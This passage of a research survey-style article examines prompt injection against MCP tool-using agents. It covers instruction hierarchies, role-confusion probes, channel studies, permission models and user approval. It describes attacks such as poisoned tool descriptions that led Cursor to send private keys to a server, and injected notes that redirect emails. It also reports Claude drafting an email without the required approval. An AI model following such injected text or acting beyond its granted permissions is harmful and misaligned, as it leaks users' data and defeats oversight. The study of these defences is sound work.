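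To check the full method, researchers reviewed 200 tools it had passed and 200 it had flagged, and found five mistakes in the first group and eight in the second. The method passed far more tools than it flagged, so if 2.5 percent of all the passed tools were inconsistent, it would have missed about 380 cases. Adding those and removing the false alarms would put the true rate nearer 13 percent of the tools with descriptions. This estimate is rough because it rests on five mistakes.

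The study counts tools rather than calls, so a tool in a neglected hobby project weighs as much as one on a server with thousands of users, and the rate users encounter could be quite different. It also covers only Python. Because it compares descriptions with code, it doesn't show how often the four hints are false.

Existing security scanners would not have helped a cautious client much. Of 197 tools that reviewers had confirmed as inconsistent, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21, though both were designed to find other problems.

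Some of the mismatches directly affect consent. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploads them to an outside service. Another is described as requiring the user's approval before it submits each order to a financial exchange, but its code submits orders immediately. A host that relied on this description might leave confirmation to the server, and then nobody would ask the user.

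## Why do language models not keep instructions and data apart?

A host can choose which servers to trust, but once it adds their text to the context, the model reads everything as one sequence of tokens. Databases once had a similar weakness, and developers found a reliable fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix.

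### The comparison with databases

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the notes server keeps its notes in such a database and looks them up by title. A careless developer might build each command by pasting the title into it. The database then has to work out from the punctuation where the title ends, so part of a title with the wrong punctuation can run as a command. This is called SQL injection, and it has let attackers read or change entire databases through an ordinary field on a web page.

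The fix is a parameterised query:

```sql
SELECT body FROM notes WHERE title = ?
```

The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the title separately. The command is already fixed, so the database can only compare the title with other titles, whatever the title contains. Nobody has to recognize a hostile title for this to work. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

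A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a database query, which keeps data separate from the command. A title inserted through a placeholder affects what the database returns, but the command alone fixes the operation. When a model is asked to summarize notes, the request and the notes both become tokens, and the model uses all of them to predict the next one. The same calculation determines what the model does and what the summary says, so the notes can affect both.

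David C concludes that the usual defences, such as marking some text as data or training a model to put instructions first, add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

### Role labels and the ranking of sources

Models get some information about where text came from, because the software around them places special tokens before and after each part of the context to mark its role, such as system, user or tool. But *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out that system and user instructions still share one channel as plain text, separated only by these tokens. Training encourages the model to give system text priority, but nothing enforces this.

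OpenAI ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message from whoever built the application. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule. Let $R$ be the set of responses still allowed, which at first contains every possible response, and go through the roles from the highest down. If $C$ is the set of responses that satisfy the next role's instructions, then

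$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R \cap C & \text{when the two sets overlap,} \\ R & \text{when they do not.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the formula drops the user's instruction. The formula works less well for the notes assistant, where the user asks for a summary and the notes contain a request to send Maya a copy. One response can satisfy both requests, so the formula, read literally, keeps the one in the notes. To exclude it, the model needs a further rule that requests in tool results have no authority. That rule is too strict when the user has asked the assistant to take care of the follow-ups in the notes.

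The original version of the ranking, from 2024, placed tool definitions in the system message, the highest level. This is reasonable if the application's own developers wrote the tools. With MCP, the server's developer writes the tool descriptions, so a host that kept this layout would put a third party's text in the most trusted part of the context.

### What training on the ranking achieves

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. A second model kept writing low-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a high-ranking rule, and a short program checked whether it had followed the rule. After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100 percent of a fixed set of injection attacks against agents, up from 44 percent.

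People who could revise their attacks still sometimes succeeded against the retrained model. OpenAI paid 127 people to try to make the models break their rules, with bonuses for success. They succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the retrained one, although they made more attempts against the retrained model, about 52 per task compared with 33. The tasks involved things like secret PINs and banned words rather than tool calls, so the 11.7 percent is not a success rate against agents. The results suggest that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep trying.

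Training changes how likely each output is, but it does not add a step that keeps low-ranking text out of the calculation. Models differ greatly in how well they follow the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between sources, running each test five times. On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6 percent of its conflicts with the user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6 percent of its conflicts with a tool result. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent, and a model that did well on one kind of conflict did not necessarily do well on the other.

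The average also combines failures that differ widely in seriousness. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, several models that usually resisted unauthorized tool actions were more easily led to change the language or facts of their answers. An assistant might refuse to email a stranger but still follow an instruction in the notes to give the user a false summary.

Developers can also write a warning into the context. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested one on agents that had a malicious tool installed, with a description that hid what the tool did. The warning told the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and to refuse to call it if inspection was impossible. This cut the share of cases in which the model at least partly went along with the tool from 90.6 to 9.4 percent. When the agent's memory also contained a false record that the user had approved the tool, the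 share rose to 61.7 percent. Adding a sentence that described the memory as unverified lowered it to 4.4 percent.

The result also depended on the model. The warning could override the memory with GLM, but the memory dominated with DeepSeek and MiniMax. Han therefore describes a label as a weight rather than a switch. A sufficiently confident title can cancel a label's effect, but not the separation that a parameterised query enforces.

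### Who seems to be speaking

One reason role labels are unreliable may be that models infer the source of a text partly from how it reads. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for evidence of this in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a passage's label from the activations. Since the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels affected the activations.

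They next applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The average probability the probe assigned to that text being reasoning was 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with all labels removed, and 85 percent with the user label on the whole conversation. The style of the text was enough to produce the same internal pattern as the reasoning label, and the user label did not remove it.

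In the result that matters most for agents, Ye and colleagues took user-written text from 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. Across four open models, the probe still gave this text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool text.

They also compared these readings with what agents did. In 1,000 attempts, web pages contained the same command to send out a private file, with different text around it. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probe's user reading for the command was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because the command stayed the same, but the surrounding text could also have affected the model in ways that the probe does not measure. The four models are fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

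### The same instruction in different places

If a text's source matters to a model, moving an instruction from one source to another should change how often the model follows it. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested this on ten open-weight models with 98 cases. The harmful instruction was in a tool's description in 50 cases and in a tool's result in 24. In the other 24, one tool's description contained an instruction to do something extra whenever the model used another tool.

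Each case had a matching version in which the user's message contained the same instruction, word for word. In one case, the instruction was to send an email to another address instead of to the person the user had named. The attack counted as a success only if the model called the legitimate mail tool with the wrong address.

At first the researchers compared the tool version with a plain chat in which the model had no tools, and this turned out to be misleading. Qwen3 Next 80B followed 16.0 percent of the instructions in plain chat and 41.5 percent through tools, as though it trusted tools more than users. But when the instruction was in the user's message and the model also had the tools, it followed 83.7 percent. It had mostly been reluctant to act without tools. The main measure, a version of what Syed and Yasaei call the Safety Asymmetry Score, therefore gives the model the same tools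 on both sides:

$$\text{SAS}_{\text{trust}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{user's message, same tools}}$$

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.3% when the instruction came from the tool and 36.7% when it came from the user, so its score is about +10.5 percentage points. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 25.2% and 73.1%, so its score is about −48.0 points. Both scores were calculated before the rates were rounded.

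| Model | Trained for | Success through the tool (%) | Success through the user's message, same tools (%) | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Tool use | 47.3 | 36.7 | +10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | Tool use | 37.1 | 35.4 | +1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Tool use | 43.9 | 45.6 | −1.7 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | Tool use | 34.7 | 61.2 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Tool use | 41.5 | 83.7 | −42.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | General use | 59.2 | 85.7 | −26.5 |
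| DeepSeek V3 | General use | 45.6 | 75.9 | −30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General use | 39.3 | 74.6 | −35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General use | 40.1 | 79.3 | −39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General use | 25.2 | 73.1 | −48.0 |

The mean is −11.6 points for the five models trained for tool use and −35.8 for the five general ones. Syed and Yasaei counted a model as trained for tool use if its maker's documentation presented tool use as a main aim of training. The 24.2-point gap persisted when they controlled for model size and when they moved the doubtful cases to the other group. But two of the five tool-use models score like the general models, so the category is a poor predictor of any single model's score.

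Under the ranking of sources, a model should have a strongly negative score, because a user, unlike a tool description, has the right to redirect an email. But the score doesn't measure safety. Qwen3 235B discounted tool text far more than GLM 4.6 did, but followed more of the harmful instructions that came through tools (59.2 percent against 37.1) because it followed nearly everything.

### Descriptions and results

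The most important finding for MCP is that instructions succeeded more often in descriptions than in results, both of which a server supplies. In models trained for tool use, the success rates were 53.3 percent for descriptions and 6.7 percent for results. In general models, they were 46.0 and 16.7 percent. Descriptions had the higher rate in nine of the ten models, all except Gemma. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data.

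The 50 description cases and the 24 result cases are different sets, and their texts were not equally persuasive, although the paper presents them as the same content in two places. The published counts show how often each set worked when placed in the user's message, which allows a rough correction for the difference in persuasiveness.

| Models | Place of the instruction | Success there (%) | Success of the same texts in the user's message (%) | First rate as a share of the second |
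|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Description | 53.3 | 60.4 | 88% |
| Tool use | Result | 6.7 | 26.1 | 26% |
| General use | Description | 46.0 | 90.1 | 51% |
| General use | Result | 16.7 | 43.3 | 38% |

In models trained for tool use, an instruction kept most of its effect when it appeared in a tool description but lost most of it when it appeared in a tool result. The difference was much smaller in general models after this adjustment. The finding is therefore fairly secure for the kind of model used to build agents, but weaker for models as a whole.

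The way agents work also gives reason to expect this. A model has to follow a tool's description to use the tool properly, for instance when it specifies a date format. Training for tool use rewards following descriptions, and the training data may contain few that a model should disobey. Syed and Yasaei likewise suggest that each model's profile reflects which sources it learned to trust in training, though they did not test this by training a model.

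The low rate for tool results is consistent with the findings of Ye and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. In one of their agent tests, ordinary injections in a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on all but one model. Text in a tool result usually has little authority, but the attacks that succeed tend to be those that the model represents as coming from the user. An average over 24 fixed cases is weak evidence of how often an attacker who looks for such attacks would succeed.

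Syed and Yasaei also found that no model made the harmful call when it had the same tools but no harmful instruction. When they showed the hostile description as catalogue text for a tool that the model could not call, the attack's success rate fell to about 25 percent in both groups, so the description had some effect even then. Instructions in the system message succeeded in 49.7 percent of cases for tool-use models and 56.5 percent for general ones, compared with about 41 percent through tools.

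They also trained probes on the internal activations of two of the models, using only the description cases. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe could tell harmful from harmless instructions with 87 to 99 percent accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same channel. A probe trained on user messages and tested on tool descriptions, or the reverse, did much worse, and at the deepest layer tested its accuracy was close to chance. GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern. A monitor trained to spot harmful instructions in user messages could therefore miss the same instructions in a tool description.

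The researchers then copied activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. Copying from the later layers moved the model's output toward its response to the harmful prompt, so those activations influence what the model does. In Llama, however, the first token differed between the two prompts in only six of the 50 cases. No one examined the result cases in this way, so the reason for the contrast between descriptions and results remains unknown.

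The servers in this study were simulations that reproduced the text a model would see, and each case was a single exchange in English with a fixed attack. The rates also depend on the cases. When the same ten models faced 379 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark based on real servers, attack success rates were only 1.8 to 20.8 percent, although the models ranked in a similar order. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a closed frontier model such as Claude or Gemini.

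### Building the distinction into the model

A label made of tokens is one more piece of text for the model to interpret. Some researchers have tried to put the distinction deeper. A model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and in an ordinary model the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in the notes. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this for data. They split the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotated every pair by 90 degrees:

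$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (-b, a)$$

The application specifies which text is data, such as everything in an email, and nothing written in the email can undo the rotation. The rotation is therefore closer to a parameterised query than a role label is.

The researchers measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or among the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first position but not in the second. After ordinary training that included no attacks, models with the rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than standard versions of the same models. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of injection tests and from 45 to 36 percent on another.

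Over a third of the attacks in the harder set still worked, even though the rotation is impossible to forge. The database's placeholder ensures that the title is treated as data, whereas the rotation only gives the model reliable information about which text is data, and the model still has to learn from examples how to use that information. Zverev and colleagues tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on single exchanges without tools, and larger models trained against attacks might do better. Their method also requires knowing in advance which text is data, which is simple for an email program and harder for an assistant whose user tells it to follow the instructions in a document.

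### Proofs and forecasts

David C writes in one passage that it is very possible that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and states flatly in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". The design of today's standard models includes no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but the claim that nobody will ever build a model with a reliable one is a forecast.

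Several researchers have tried to replace the forecast with a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, begin with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}),$$

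where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Embeddings in an ordinary model certainly overlap, since both kinds of text use the same words. For the later layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume that they do. Their measurements on one small model show that the representations differ by varying amounts from layer to layer, which does not establish an overlap.

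The proof's other main step concerns training. There are endless ways to write the same request, and training covers a finite number of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This is true of nearly everything that a program learns from examples. The next step in the proof is that the model fails on a new example, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee, because a model can handle an example correctly without having seen it in training. The argument supports the claim that training alone gives no guarantee, but not the stronger claim that every such model has a successful attack against it.

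Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide on tool calls. They cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. ASIDE still fails in some cases, which suggests that an unforgeable mark is not enough by itself.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a narrower theorem about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Suppose a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar results. A prompt on the border between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Since the filter leaves those unchanged, it must leave the border prompt unchanged too. The theorem does not cover filters that can reject a prompt, or changes to the model itself.

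A different objection would hold even if models separated instructions from data perfectly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction. An agent that ignores it will refuse refunds that really were approved, and one that believes it will pay anyone who makes the claim. If the agent sees exactly the same thing in the honest and the dishonest case, it has to pay with the same probability $p$ in both:

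$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{chance of paying a false claim}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{chance of refusing a true one}} = 1$$

Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. The mail server had this problem when it received two identical calls to email Maya, and the model has it here even though it can read the whole context. The proof doesn't show that such pairs of cases always exist. A signed approval, or a question to the head of department, would let the model tell these two apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian forecast that agents with more independence will more often have to act on claims they can't check.

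Clearer instructions from the user can remove some of the uncertainty. The same researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the assistant to do something the user had authorized, such as updating a tracker, and to send a message to someone outside the company, which the user had not authorized. The emails contained no forged approval or other trick. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had also said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent one in 12 percent of scenarios, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

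## Why is permission to use a tool not enough?

In those scenarios the assistant had permission to send email, so no access rule stopped it from writing to someone outside the company. Security researchers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy," a term that comes from an accident with a billing file in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns users' code into something the machine can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory and wrote debugging information to any file the user named. To let the compiler record statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

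One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to a particular file.

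The notes-and-mail assistant is in much the same position. Its access token lets it send email from the user's account. The visitor who added a line to Monday's notes has no such token, so the mail server would reject a request directly from the visitor. But if the assistant acts on the line, it sends the email with the user's authority, and the token doesn't show who the assistant is sending it for.

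Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not pass one for the billing file unless they already had that capability.

A host could borrow this idea and let the assistant email only people whom the user has named. An instruction in the notes to write to a stranger would then fail. But the comparison with the compiler is imperfect. The compiler's programmer knew which output was which, because the statistics file was named in the code and the other file was named by the user. A language model composes the whole email from one context, so if it has permission to email Maya, it could send her something that the visitor wanted her to have.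 And if the user asks the assistant to handle the follow-ups in the notes, the host can't know beforehand which addresses to allow. David C of the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" for this kind of reason.

### Trust that changes with what the agent reads

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to permissions that stay fixed while the agent's reliability changes. Most systems check a program's permissions only when it logs in. That is reasonable for a program that behaves the same way all day, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read. The same permission to read email lets an assistant summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links.

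Shi, Du and colleagues divide an agent's work into three stages. Belief is the agent's picture of the situation, built from everything in its context. Intention is the plan it forms from that picture. Permission is what the surrounding system then lets it do. In the second run of the example, the belief is that Maya should get a copy of the notes, the intention is to email her, and the permission is the access token. They propose that the permission should depend on the quality of the belief and the intention:

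$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R} \geq \theta$$

The belief score $T_B$ multiplies scores for the reliability of the sources, the model's certainty, and the consistency of its conclusions over repeated attempts. The intention score $T_I$ multiplies trust in the tool by the safety of what the tool is likely to return. The risk $R$ is the largest of the scores for the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far its effects could spread. The system goes ahead with the action above an upper threshold, asks the user between that and a lower threshold, and refuses below the lower one.

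The numbers in the following table are invented. Every trust score is 1 except the safety of returned text, which is 0.9, and the reliability of the source, which falls to 0.2 when Maya's address comes from the notes. The lower threshold is 1.0 and the upper threshold is 1.2.

| Run | Source of the address | Trust | Ratio if risk is 0.6 | Ratio if risk is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the notes to go to Maya | User | 0.90 | 1.5 (send) | 0.90 (refuse) |
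| User asks for a summary only | Notes | 0.18 | 0.3 (refuse) | 0.18 (refuse) |
| User delegates the follow-ups in the notes | Notes | 0.18 | 0.3 (refuse) | 0.18 (refuse) |

With a risk of 0.6, the rule allows the first email and blocks the second. It also blocks the third, which the user wanted, as would any check based only on where the address came from.

A risk of 0.6 is also too low, because the survey gives sending an email as an example of a maximally irreversible action, which would have a risk of 1, the top of the scale. Trust can't exceed 1 either, so no email could pass a threshold above 1, even if the user had clearly asked for it. A developer could lower the thresholds, but the survey gives no method for setting them.

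The table's results also depend on the host knowing where the address came from. Shi, Du and colleagues describe the belief score as a property of the whole context, which includes the notes in all three runs. If the score is calculated that way, the first run could lose as much trust as the other two.

The survey also offers only proxies for trust, not a way to measure it. It suggests estimating the model's certainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, and trust in a tool from how consistently different models call it in a benchmark. Neither shows whether the tool is deceptive. The survey also suggests that trust in text from outside tools should fall as the syntax becomes more complex. The visitor's line is hard to score this way because it is a simple sentence in a document with no fixed structure.

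The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the survey's two case studies. In one, an agent reads a web advertisement containing an instruction to transfer money. The ratio is 0.027, far below any threshold, so the rule requires a refusal, but the system in the case study asks the user to confirm instead. Shi, Du and colleagues say they mean the framework to organize research, not to serve as a rigid guide. It is useful as a diagnosis, but a developer could not build the rule from what they provide.

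### What the undecidability proof rules out

The same survey offers a proof that permissions set in advance must fail. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any agent would ever break a given rule, such as a ban on deleting the system's files. For any computer program, one could build an agent that ignores all outside instructions, runs the program internally, and deletes those files if and only if the program finishes. Checking whether this agent would break the rule would then also determine whether the program finishes. No procedure can determine that for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the perfect checker can't exist.

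The argument is correct for a checker that has to judge every possible agent before the agent runs. But a host can still refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, by comparing the request with the rule. The host doesn't need to know whether the program inside the agent will ever finish.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved a similar result for ordinary access control in *Protection in Operating Systems*: no algorithm can decide, for every protection system, whether an unreliable user could end up with a right they should not have. They noted that the question might still be decidable for a particular system, and gave an algorithm for one restricted class, which they conceded was not very realistic. Operating systems still refuse forbidden requests despite this result.

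Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce rules about who may perform which operation. It can also enforce one of the paper's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, because it only has to track whether the program has read a file. On the notes-and-mail assistant, this ban would reliably stop the unwanted email in the second run, but it would also stop the email in the first run, where the user asked for the notes to go to Maya.

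Shi, Du and colleagues also argue against permission checks that consider the current context. They point out that a harmless-looking action may prepare for a harmful one, and that predicting everything an agent will do next runs into the halting problem. But a monitor doesn't have to predict the harmful step if it can recognize it when it comes. A call the user did not want is harder to catch if the rules permit it.

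Schneider's treatment of information flow helps explain the difficulty. Whether one value influenced another in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, where the first value was different. A monitor has access only to the current run, so it can't enforce a ban on such influence exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that also blocks harmless runs. Similarly, whether the visitor's line caused the email to Maya depends on whether the assistant would have written the email without that line.

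### What hosts show the user

One remedy is to show the user each tool call and let them decide whether to run it, since they usually know what they asked for. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. All four asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but let the user switch to running tools automatically. All except Cline hid a call's arguments and results behind a short summary unless the user expanded it. In one test, a hostile tool description changed the recipient of an email, and a user of those three hosts who didn't expand the summary would have seen only that the email was sent successfully. The displays may have changed since these 2025 versions.

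The approval a user gives when installing a server is weaker still. The user may see a list of tools, and some hosts also show their descriptions. But the server can change its tools later without a new approval, as the NSA warned, and Li and Gao found that hosts fetched new descriptions when they restarted or reconnected, without checking what had changed. The user can't review tool results at all during installation, because they don't exist yet. For example, a visitor might write in the notes months after the user installs the notes server.

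Permissions given during use can outlast their purpose. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, reopening an old session also restored the file access that the user had granted in it, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the application. The Claude chatbot once created a draft email without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, requested approval for every action that its permission settings covered.

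Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set their own permissions. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. Two others learned from each decision to allow or deny an action but gave users no way to undo what the system had learned, which assumes that one decision will suit all later circumstances.

### How well people review calls

Frequent permission prompts can make users less likely to refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. A better test had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Partway through, one prompt showed a plainly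 dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would matter less to them than in their own projects. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and an unwanted email to a colleague would be harder to spot.

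Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, and a user who approves the command also approves whatever the script contains.

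People don't seem to make up for this by noticing afterwards that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed the attack. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were quick to verify.

### Showing more than the next call

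A clearer prompt helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on cases that included the permitted but unwanted call. In one case, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because the agent put the full rows in the file several steps earlier.

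Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, with 20 people using each design.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
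| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them added 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so this further gain may not be real. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs. The study was small and exploratory. Half of its requests were malicious, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work, where an attack might come once in thousands of prompts.

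Even the best design let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and it took twice as long per decision as the simplest one. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session can't stop for half a minute at each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and make important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

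Asking the user to approve the email also works only if the user knows whether it should be sent. Someone who delegated the follow-ups, perhaps to avoid reading the notes, could see Maya's address, the full text of the email and the line that prompted it, and still not know whether anyone at the meeting had promised her a copy.

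## Where can injected text enter, and what can it change?

The line about Maya reached the assistant in a tool result, after the first tool had run. Other people's text can also reach the model before any tool runs, when the host summarizes a long conversation, or when another agent replies. The timing determines which decisions the text can still affect. If an injected instruction arrives after the assistant has sent the email, it can change what the assistant tells the user, but not who received the email.

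### What the model has read before each decision

Li and Gao traced the requests that hosts send to their models. Each request contains the whole tool list, so in the budget-notes task the model has text from both servers at the start. Each later run adds more text.

| Model run | Outside text that is new in this run | What the model decides next |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tool descriptions from the notes server and the mail server | Which tool to call, and which note to ask for |
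| Second | The meeting notes | Whether to send an email, to whom, and what it contains |
| Third | The mail server's confirmation | Whether to make another call, and what to tell the user |

The attack window runs from when outside text enters the context to when an action it may have influenced is executed. The developers of two servers have supplied text before any tool runs, so a window is already open when the model makes its first choice. For the `read_note` call, that window closes when the notes server carries out the request. The server's reply adds new text and opens another window, this time for the email, and every later result also opens one.

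A tool description that the model reads before the first tool call can still affect the third. A security check that starts with the first tool result misses the model's decision to make the first call, which the description may already have influenced.

### Tool poisoning

Text in the tool list can affect which tool the model picks, what it writes in the arguments, and what it does before and after the call. An injection there is called tool poisoning. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a developer of security products for agents.

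The researchers demonstrated the problem on Cursor, a popular programming assistant. They connected it to their own server, whose tool supposedly just added two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent first read a type of settings file that often holds passwords for other MCP servers, as well as the private keys that let the user log in to other computers. It then sent both to the malicious server along with the numbers.

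The tool description changed both the model's next step and the arguments it passed. This was possible because the model received the full description and followed it as guidance on using the tool, while the user saw only a simplified version. Cursor showed an approval prompt before the call, but even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the keys.

Invariant Labs staged this demonstration without a real victim and published screenshots rather than a success rate. It recommended that hosts show users the whole description and pin each tool to a fixed version. Invariant Labs mentions no fix from Cursor in the notification. Ten days later, Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, presented in its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), so it had a commercial interest in the problem as well as a real finding.

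Openly hostile descriptions seem to be uncommon in public listings. When Li and Gao ran their own scanner on servers from four public registries, it found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. The count of 18 could be too low, since a scanner finds only what its developers designed it to detect, and a server's operator can change its descriptions after a scan.

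### Why a poisoned tool need never be called

It would be natural to assume that a tool does no harm as long as nobody uses it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe the model's choice of tool in a way that shows the mistake. Let $C = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ be all the tool descriptions in the context and $P$ the prompt. The model selects the tool

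$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau_i \mid P, C)\right],$$

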